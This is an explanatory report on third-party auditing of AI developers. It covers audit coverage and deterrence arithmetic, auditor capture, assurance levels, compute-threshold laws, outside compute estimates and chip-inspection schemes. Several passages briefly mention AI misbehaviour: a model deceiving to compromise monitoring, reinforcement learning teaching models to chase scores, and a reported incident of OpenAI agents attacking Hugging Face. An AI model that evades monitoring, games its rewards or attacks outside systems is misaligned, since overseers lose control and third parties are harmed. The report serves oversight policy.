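# Third-party audits of AI compute and deployments: can coverage be sustained?

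## What outside audits of AI cover, and why coverage shrinks

In an outside audit of an AI company, a person or organization from outside the company checks its claims or actions against some standard. Most of what the public knows about an AI model comes from its developer, the company that trained it. Auditors try to establish how much of that account is true and what it leaves out. They have small staffs, work mostly at the companies' invitation, and examine products that can change within weeks.

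### What auditors check, and who they are

Auditors check training compute, models and deployments. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. It suits lawmakers because they can set a compute threshold in advance, which is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. But training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for how the field should work, notes that early rules counted only pre-training, the initial stage of training. Later training and the computing power a model uses to answer questions have since become more important. To verify a compute figure, an auditor needs a systematic account of what the company's chips were doing. The same account can reveal training runs that the company never disclosed.

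Tests of models measure what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can write working attack code or whether it deceives its users. An outside body that runs such tests is an evaluator. Deployment means putting an AI system to use, among the public or inside the company that built it. A deployed system includes the model, filters, standing instructions and access to tools such as web search. A developer who relaxes a filter or adds a tool can change the risk without changing the model, so a good result on the model alone may not hold for the system.

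Outside auditors fall into four groups by how they are funded. Volunteers read public documents in their own time. Nonprofits, such as the evaluator METR, rely on donations and grants. Contracted auditors are paid by the organization they check. Public inspectors work for governments. The largest such body for AI, the UK AI Security Institute, reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. Contracted auditors may see a good deal of private information, which volunteers never see, but unlike volunteers they depend on the developer for their next job.

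### How coverage falls on a constant budget

Coverage is the share of what auditors should check that they have checked thoroughly and recently enough for others to rely on the result. It has breadth (how many companies, models and kinds of risk auditors reach), depth (how thoroughly they examine each) and freshness (how recently they did so). An audit scheme can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

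*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurement of breadth and depth, for social impacts such as bias, privacy and energy use. It scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders, on a scale from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the sampling, since the search for outside papers kept only peer-reviewed ones. The scores also measure how fully people reported a test, not whether the test was sound. The finding on breadth is more reliable. Outside evaluators concentrated on popular American models, then Chinese ones, and left less prominent models largely unexamined. They also couldn't fill every gap that developers left, because without figures from the company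 they could report little about energy use or the working conditions of content moderators.

Audit coverage can fall even when nobody cuts audit resources. Suppose an evaluator has 6,000 staff hours a year and a proper check of one model takes 300, so it can check 20 models a year. If there are 20 models in the first year and the number grows by half each year, the evaluator can check all of them in the first year but only two-thirds in the second.

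| Year | Models to check | Full checks possible | Share checked | Hours per model if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 300 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 67% | 200 |
| 3 | 45 | 20 | 44% | 133 |
| 4 | 68 | 20 | 29% | 88 |

The growth rate is invented, though the real number of large models has also been rising. By the fourth year, the evaluator must either skip seven in ten models or give every model less than a third of the time it needs. The second option looks better in an annual report because every model is listed as checked, but coverage is then zero under the definition above.

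Coverage shrinks further if developers revise their models so often that a check is good for only six months. Each model then needs two checks a year, so 20 checks keep only 10 of the 68 models current, or 15 percent. Even six months may be too long, since Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They would set the frequency of checks by how fast the subject changes, with annual or semiannual reviews of slow-changing matters such as company governance, a new review after each major release or incident, and automated monitoring of settings that change daily.

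In practice budgets do not stay constant either. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, listed sustainable funding among the unsolved problems in outside assessment. Auditors can lose staff even when their funding holds. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, observed that few people combine the technical and governance skills an AI auditor needs, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away.

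Auditors depend on the auditee for access and time. A developer decides whether an evaluator sees anything beyond the public product. Brundage and colleagues report that some query caps are low enough to hamper evaluations, and that some providers switch to a weaker model when their servers are busy without telling the tester. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, whereas aviation certification takes months.

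Political support is harder to measure, but it affects what companies choose to do. An employee of one developer told Reuel and colleagues that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay." Environmental reporting has also declined. On the same 0-to-3 scale, the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25, and the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. These scores rate the developers' own reports, not audits, but auditors work from such reports, and a company that no longer fears questions about a topic has less reason to let outsiders examine it. An audit scheme has lapsed once effective checking ends, even if the scheme still formally exists.

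### When audits deter cheating

Audits also influence companies that no auditor visits that year. The standard account is a simple comparison. An auditee complies when the chance of being caught, times the penalty, exceeds the gain from cheating:

p × F > G

where p is the chance of being caught, F the penalty and G the gain. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) the same threshold marks the point at which auditing removes the profit from gaming a rule. That result assumes auditees can observe how often audits happen. Where inspections are hidden, auditees act on the chance they believe in, so a widely reported budget cut can weaken deterrence before the auditor has skipped a single visit.

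The chance of being caught depends on the number and quality of audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of an organization's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a given fault in one audit is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 percent. Over three yearly audits, it rises to 1 − 0.68³, or about 69 percent, if the fault persists.

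Suppose an auditor samples companies instead of controls. It visits 8 of 20 developers a year, chosen at random, and detects cheating in 80 percent of visits to developers that cheat. Each developer would gain $2 million by cheating, and the penalty is $10 million. A cheater has a 32 percent chance of being caught, so the expected penalty is $3.2 million and all 20 comply. If the auditor makes only 4 visits, the chance of being caught drops to 16 percent. The expected penalty is then $1.6 million, less than the gain, so all 20 have reason to cheat.

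As audits are cut, there is little warning before compliance collapses. At 6 audits, the expected penalty is $2.4 million and every company still complies, so whoever cut the first two audits can point to a clean record. The break-even point is 5 audits, below which every company would gain by breaking the rules. Real companies differ in how much they stand to gain, so compliance would fall more gradually, but probably still steeply where competitors face similar temptations.

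To make up for the missing audits, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favors better detection and better targeting over more auditors. Better detection is not enough in this example, because 4 audits give only a 20 percent chance of catching a cheater even if the auditor never misses anything, and 20 percent is just the break-even point. Targeting helps when some companies are more likely to cheat than others, but here they are all alike. In theory, a penalty above $12.5 million would restore deterrence.

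Game theory gives a reason to doubt that last remedy, larger penalties. If audits are costly and the auditor isn't required to do a fixed number, it will audit only as often as seems worthwhile. A larger penalty makes companies more careful at first, but the auditor then audits less, and cheating returns to its earlier level. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) contains a version of this "paradox of penalties," in which a larger penalty lowers the rate of auditing while the rate of good behavior depends only on the auditor's own payoffs. Researchers have disputed how well the paradox holds when the game repeats or has many players. Still, it suggests that a funded obligation to carry out a fixed number of audits can deter cheating in a way that a large fine alone cannot.

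Much AI auditing is also voluntary, and in those cases the penalty F is little more than embarrassment or a lost customer. If F is small enough, no frequency of audits satisfies the condition.

### Collusion and capture

This section has so far assumed that the auditor is honest. Collusion is an agreement, open or tacit, between auditor and auditee to misreport. In capture, money, access, career prospects or familiarity gradually bias the auditor's judgment in the auditee's favor. Unlike a colluding auditor, who knows the report is false, a captured auditor may believe it.

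Collusion is easier to model because a bribe has a price. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes a scheme in which a panel of auditors votes on whether add-ons for language models are safe. An auditor who votes with the consensus earns a reward, and one who casts a false verdict loses a larger deposit. Honest voting is the only stable strategy as long as the reward exceeds any bribe a developer would offer. If shrinking budgets reduce the reward, a smaller bribe could be enough to sway an auditor. A back-check, which is a second, independent check of an auditor's work, makes collusion riskier for both the auditor and the developer.

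Auditors can lose their independence without being bribed. Brundage and colleagues describe how an evaluator's access to the next model depends on staying on good terms with the developer, which creates pressure to soften findings. Many of the field's experts hold shares in the companies, and barring them all might leave too few people to do the work. Auditors also have few clients to draw income from. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An auditor that served only leading AI developers, in equal shares, would need at least seven of them to stay under 15 percent. Back-checks by a second auditor help less here, because that auditor may depend on the same few companies.

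In the deterrence example, capture lowers the quality of each audit but not the number of audits. If familiarity cuts the auditor's detection rate from 80 to 40 percent, 8 audits yield a 16 percent chance of catching a cheat, the same as 4 audits at the original rate. The scheme has then lapsed even though it is still fully funded.

### How deep an audit goes

Two audits of the same company can differ enormously in what they are able to find. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. Brundage left OpenAI and founded AVERI, which promotes AI auditing but does not conduct audits. The assurance levels rise with the auditor's time and access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a system inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of its workings, and white-box access opens the whole model.

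| Level | Time | Access | What can still escape the auditor | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box use of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems and training runs; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box use of key systems; samples of logs; compute allocation records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
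| 3, high | Several years | White-box use of all models; full compute accounting; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections of sites; tests of the chips | Wholly new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The forecasts for the upper two levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon. For training compute, the step from level 2 to level 3 matters most, because below level 3 an auditor largely takes the company's compute figures on trust and cannot rule out a hidden training run. The proposal sets level 1 as the minimum for all leading developers and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced.

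On a fixed budget, deeper audits mean fewer audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. At those prices, $6 million a year would pay for 10 to 20 audits at level 1, no more than 6 at level 2, or continuous oversight of one or two companies. Kahn reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million goal to pay 14 staff for two years.

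Current practice is at or below the bottom of this scale. Brundage and colleagues concluded that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, and they counted only a few early assessments as reaching level 1. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer. Assessments were done once, and developers often updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess them. Assessments focused on the model and seldom covered internal deployments or how the company makes decisions. Dedicated evaluation organizations probably employed only a few hundred people in total, and they depended on the companies' goodwill.

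Some of this rests on the writers' experience, and several of them work for organizations that would gain from a larger market for audits. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have the opposite interest, agrees on much of it. It found that few organizations can do rigorous assessments, and conceded that a one-time review may miss later changes.

### Which audits governments should run

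If auditors cannot check everything, someone has to decide who checks what. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes in fields including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies are the most independent auditors but are slow to add staff. Auditors selected by their clients can expand quickly but have a motive to be lenient so that they will be chosen again.

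The paper turns this trade-off into a procedure for choosing an auditor. The first step is to assess how critical the audit is, based on how severe and uncertain the risk is, how costly the claims are to verify, and how sensitive the information is. The next is to estimate how many audits there will be and identify who has, or could efficiently build, the skills and access to do them. American regulators of nuclear cybersecurity do much of the work themselves, while private parties do most of the testing of radio devices, which are numerous and pose comparatively little risk.

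For AI, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take a direct part in gray-box and white-box tests of models for critical risks, such as those to national security. Private firms under public oversight would handle governance and security audits, along with routine black-box benchmarks. Even this narrower public role would take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union, because testing for a single threat may require up to a dozen auditors. This rough estimate is scaled to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and the industry has since grown. Stein and colleagues also base their proposal on how existing regimes divide the work, assuming that a division that fits an industry's conditions is effective without measuring its results.

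Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors more strongly. They doubt that governments can pay and keep enough specialists, and they do not want oversight of AI concentrated in one institution. Under their proposal, governments would accredit auditors, set minimum requirements and punish negligent work, though they acknowledge that level 4 would probably need direct government involvement. Both camps would leave routine audits to private firms, but they disagree about the most sensitive tests.

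The case for public auditors of the most advanced AI models depends on the number of developers staying small. Stein and colleagues reason that a slow-growing public body can cope because few companies can afford to train these models. If more companies reach that level, the work will grow fastest for public bodies, which are the auditors least able to hire. To prepare for this, Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and industry to call on when demand jumps.

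## Tracking training compute through company reports and outside estimates

A government needs a list of AI models before it can decide who audits which one, and that list is usually based on training compute. Officials can ask companies how much compute they used, or outsiders can estimate it. The United States' attempt to collect this information from companies lasted less than fifteen months.

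### The federal reporting scheme, 2023 to 2025

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest AI models and computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024). Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to describe the work, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters had to report their location and capacity if the chips were in one data center, on a fast network, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per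 second.

Officials could check the model reports against the cluster reports. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. Chips in a real training run reach perhaps a third of their theoretical speed, so five weeks is more realistic. If a company owned such a cluster and reported no large training run, Commerce would have had a reason to ask how it was using the chips.

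In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce was already requiring companies to report. That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports regular in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal kept the model threshold at 10^26 operations and the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second, with a somewhat faster network, and companies would report their plans for the next six months. The bureau would then send follow-up questions. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that "covered U.S. persons" would have to report every quarter, so a developer with no American presence would not have had to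 report.

The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Defense Production Act still allowed such surveys, but Commerce was no longer required to run them. The scheme lapsed without a budget cut because it depended on an order that a president could revoke alone. The government lost its advance notice of training runs, which outsiders would struggle to provide.

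### What state and European laws still require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). All covered developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours when someone's life is in danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

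None of these duties requires a company to report its compute. The company calculates its own total, and if it concludes that it stayed under 10^26, it sends the state nothing that would let anyone check. The calculation is not trivial, because the statute counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) along with the original run.

New York and Illinois have passed laws comparable to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice, still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's system for years.

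The European Union's AI Act goes further on compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also record the compute it used and give that record to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission can designate models below the threshold and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

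| Scheme | Compute threshold | What officials learn about compute | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data); clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Current and planned runs; location and size of clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Only that a developer considers itself covered | In force |
| New York | 10^26 | Much the same as in California | Enacted |
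| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice of each model above the threshold; the figure on request | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |

### How outsiders estimate training compute

Where companies do not have to disclose training compute, most people rely on Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Its staff estimate training compute mainly by counting the operations that the training needed or by working from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

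Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shows how the methods work, because Meta published enough to use both. The model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters afterward:

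6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The hardware method starts with the 30.84 million hours of chip time Meta reported on Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. The two methods agree if the chips averaged 35 percent of full speed. Someone with only the hardware figures would have to guess that percentage, and a guess between 30 and 50 percent gives a total between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations.

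Most leading developers publish neither the tokens nor the chip time, so outside estimators have to multiply several guesses together. Suppose news reports and permits suggest that a company used between 20,000 and 40,000 H100s for 60 to 120 days, at 30 to 50 percent of full speed. The low end of every range gives 3 × 10^25 operations, and the high end gives 2 × 10^26. That is good enough to rank the model among its rivals, but not to determine whether California's law applies, because the law's threshold of 10^26 lies inside the range.

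Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by how uncertain they are. For the best grade, it is 90 percent confident that the true figure lies within a factor of about three of its estimate. For the weaker grades, the factors are about ten and thirty. Developers can count their own compute much more accurately, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines ask them for an error of no more than 30 percent.

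When even chip numbers are missing, estimators can work backward from a model's benchmark scores, assuming that models with similar abilities took similar compute. This is the weakest method, and it overestimates compute for developers who train more efficiently than their rivals. If one developer trains an equally capable model with a quarter of the compute, an estimate based on its rivals will be four times the true figure.

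Data centers are easier to see than training runs. Epoch AI tracks them using satellite images, building and power permits, and company announcements. Large AI sites need a great deal of cooling equipment, much of it visible from above, and the amount of cooling indicates how much electricity a site can use. Analysts then use the electricity figure to estimate how many chips are inside. Repeated images show construction progress, so Epoch AI can also forecast when a site will open. However, images reveal little about what the chips are doing. A building full of chips may be training a new model, answering customers' questions or serving several tenants at once, and finding out would require a kind of physical inspection that no AI company now faces.

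The project covers only part of the world's AI compute, about 15 percent when it began in November 2025. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The same page estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025. Adding the AI labs of Google and Meta probably still brings the total to less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. An auditor with a perfect view of these five best-known developers would therefore probably have missed most of the world's AI chips. Much of the remaining compute does ordinary commercial work, but nobody outside can say how much.

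Nobody has a full list of models to compare Epoch AI's database with, so the share it covers is hard to state. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. It warns that models well behind the leaders are less likely to meet its criteria for inclusion or to have public documentation, so counts at a fixed threshold become less complete over time.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

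Companies used to publish their training compute. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 put the model's training compute at about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the compute, the hardware and the size of the model, citing competition and safety. Meta continued to publish its figures, but withholding them became normal among developers of the strongest closed models.

Disclosure picked up again in the second half of 2026, with each company choosing its own format. In September, Anthropic described how it had divided its research compute in one week of July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reported that safety work took 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development, and 12 percent of the part that AI agents directed. Anthropic did not disclose the total.

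A slide linked to Anthropic's stock offering in November was even vaguer. It plotted "compute multipliers" from July 2024 to October 2026 on a vertical axis with no numbers, and a footnote called the points illustrative. Co-founder Tom Brown explained in the investor presentation that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that successive multipliers compound. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) reports that researchers disagreed over whether the chart meant anything, and that one site could not confirm where the slide came from. The offering documents reported a more than fourfold gain in "compute efficiency," but this measured revenue per unit of compute, not training efficiency.

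Anthropic made a more useful disclosure on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that some were well below 10^26, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

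The statement gives a ceiling for most models but no figure for any one of them, and only Anthropic has the records behind it. Anthropic had a motive to give a low figure, because two weeks earlier it had been selling shares partly on its training efficiency. But McCandlish also said that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, and he used it to argue for a stricter threshold that would cover more of the company's own models. The statement seems credible, and the outside estimates erred in the direction one would expect if outsiders had judged an efficient developer by its rivals' efficiency.

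It also means that much of the public debate about who falls under which law has relied on figures that were too high. For example, assuming that the leading Claude models were all above 10^26 would have meant overestimating the reach of SB 53.

### How a fixed threshold loses coverage

Algorithms improve, so each year a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of ability. This gain is hard to measure because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, leaving no common test for old and new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models from different years, and puts the gain at about sixfold a year. An earlier estimate for language models was closer to threefold, so the table shows both.

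| Time since a capability first took 10^26 operations | Compute needed, sixfold gains | Compute needed, threefold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, the training compute needed for a capability that just reached California's threshold drops below the European threshold after about 15 months. At the slower rate, this takes a little over two years.

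Suppose that training a model to a certain level of hacking ability first takes slightly more than 10^26 operations, and that 12 developers do so in the first year. In the second year another 12 developers reach the same level with 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and in the third year 24 more do so with even less. Under a rule with a 10^26 threshold, the first 12 must report and the later 36 need not. The state therefore knows about every developer with this ability in the first year, half of them in the second and a quarter in the third, even though its budget and staff stay the same. The numbers of developers are invented, but coverage would fall in this way whenever the compute needed for an ability falls and other developers catch up.

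Anthropic's statement weakens the assumption that the leading developers will stay above the threshold by spending their efficiency gains on stronger models instead of cheaper ones. The statement also fits with where the gains have come from, since a company can improve a model a great deal through reinforcement learning and better algorithms without a much larger training run. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left out the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a site that hosts AI models.

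Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated the total compute that will be available for AI, then divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. It forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. An evaluator with time for 20 full checks a year would need two to seven years to check every model above 10^26 once, and five to fifteen years to check every model above 10^25. Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 would rise from about 10 in 2026 to more than 200 in 2030.

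These forecasts conflict only partly with Anthropic's figures. The forecasts assume that developers will put a steady share of their compute into large training runs. If developers shift more of it to research experiments and serving customers, fewer models will cross the threshold than predicted. But total compute is growing so fast that the count could still rise steeply. Auditors may then face both a long list of models above the threshold and a growing number of equally capable models below it.

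### Keeping, moving or replacing the threshold

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they give more warning than any other measure. A company can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, but it plans compute in advance. Compute is also easy to count and to compare across very different models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as a first filter. It argues that crossing one should trigger notification and closer examination, and that tests of the model should decide what safeguards it needs. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which preceded SB 53, likewise judged compute the most attractive of the measures based on development cost, but thought it worked best alongside others. When a threshold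 is used this way, a second filter can catch some of the models it misses.

Lowering the threshold is the simplest fix. McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October that a draft federal bill using 10^25 would eventually cover start-ups far smaller than the leading companies. A revenue condition like California's would address much of that objection, though it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. With sixfold yearly gains, moving from 10^26 to 10^25 would give the regulator about 15 months before it had to lower the threshold again.

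Kumar and Manning looked at thresholds that rise with the largest existing model. If a rule covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest, the median count stays near 15 a year, which the evaluator with 20 checks could manage. Within a factor of about 30, the median is 21 or 22. The workload becomes predictable, although these medians are highly uncertain. But coverage of any particular danger gets worse because the threshold rises while the compute needed for that danger falls. Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest model, which its developer may not disclose.

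In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by a different measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. A lower score is better. Perplexity reflects what a training run achieved, however much compute the run used, so it takes account of efficiency gains that a compute figure misses. For that reason, a METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, thought it much better than compute alone. An auditor could also check the score with little effort by running the model on a private text, provided the developer gave access to the base model, the version that exists before later training.

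The perplexity score covers only pre-training, so it misses the effects of later training. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed this out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adding that the score varies with the data and with how a developer splits text into tokens. In OpenAI's own chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although almost three years separated them. Kaplan compared two other OpenAI models, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 on the underlying loss measure (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), but o3 did better on a general index of capability (149 against 137). A limit based on pre-training alone would have restricted the weaker model first. Kaplan also warned that developers would shift effort into reinforcement learning to get around such a limit, and that flawed reinforcement learning can itself teach models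 to chase scores.

Kaplan instead proposes benchmarking the capabilities of finished models, testing whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, basing outside auditors inside the companies, and requiring a waiting period before a new model helps develop its successor. These checks would catch much of what compute figures miss. They would also cost far more per model than collecting those figures, and several require skilled auditors, who are scarce.

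California's November 2026 recommendations still rely on compute but measure it differently. Jefferson Public Radio reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) that the state would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would report quarterly how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The measure would apply to all of a company's compute, so a developer could not avoid it by training a smaller model.

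But a share is easier to manipulate than a total. Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan, notes that the law would have to define AI research tightly enough to stop companies from relabeling it. An auditor checking the reports would need records of individual computing jobs. That is closer to the full compute accounting that Brundage and colleagues reserve for their third assurance level than to anything in SB 53. The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations, and by default a law it passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations in December 2026 would take about 1.4 × 10^25 by January 2028.

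## Proposals to inspect AI chips and data centers

Nobody has examined the chips behind company reports and outside estimates of training compute, which weakens both. Since 2023, researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could do so. Most of them have in mind treaties under which governments would check one another, but a government could use the same methods to check companies on its own territory.

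### Shavit's proposal

Much of the later work builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Shavit asked how a government could be confident that nobody had used a large number of specialized AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. Consumer devices would stay outside the scheme, and developers would keep their models, data and methods secret. It would work in five steps:

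1. Chips keep a log. From time to time, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) takes a snapshot of the model's parameters, also called weights. The chip stores a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot, from which nobody can reconstruct the weights.
2. Developers keep a record of each large training run, including the data, the code, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Someone else must be able to retrace the run from it.
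3. Governments keep a registry of who owns each chip, starting at the factory and following every sale.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the registry, look for signs of tampering and read the logs.
5. The owner matches each logged fingerprint to a training record. Inspectors test the record by repeating randomly chosen stretches of the training, and then check whether the run complied with the rules.

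The log and the developer's records would be of little use without each other. The log stops the developer from leaving a run out of the records, and inspectors need the records to interpret the fingerprints.

Shavit's scheme assumes a nearly complete registry, so that nobody can secretly collect many unlisted chips. Near-complete coverage is plausible for new chips because very few factories can make them, but Shavit acknowledged that the registry would not include chips sold before it opened. The scheme also assumes that chips resist tampering, so that owners cannot switch off the logging without leaving traces that an inspector would find.

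### How many chips inspectors need to check

Inspectors can leave most chips alone because a large training run occupies many chips at once. Suppose the registry lists N chips and a forbidden run uses K of them. One randomly chosen chip misses the run with probability 1 − K/N. If inspectors choose n chips, the probability that they all miss is about (1 − K/N)^n, so the chance of finding at least one chip from the run is about

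1 − (1 − K/N)^n

For 95 percent confidence, the chance of missing must fall to 5 percent. When K/N is small, (1 − K/N)^n is close to e^(−nK/N), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So nK/N has to be about 3, which gives

n ≈ 3N/K

If the forbidden run uses 1 percent of the chips, inspectors need to sample about 300 chips, whether the registry lists one million or 20 million. Stretching out the run does not help the developer, because a run on half as many chips takes about twice as long, which gives inspectors who sample every month twice as many chances to find it. The sample has to grow if some of the run's chips hold no usable snapshot. If half of them lack one, inspectors need to sample 600 chips.

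The difficulty is that K/N shrinks each year, because efficiency gains reduce K while the total stock of chips grows. The table starts from 20 million chips, close to the world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites from Epoch AI. The table assumes that every year the stock doubles and the number of chips needed for a given capability falls to a sixth.

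| Year | Chips in the registry | Chips the forbidden run needs | Share of all chips | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 200,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 2 | 40 million | 33,300 | 0.083% | 3,600 |
| 3 | 80 million | 5,600 | 0.0069% | 43,200 |

If efficiency gains were threefold instead of sixfold, the third-year sample would be 10,800. A threshold that rose with the largest runs would keep the sample near 300 but, like any rising threshold, would reduce coverage.

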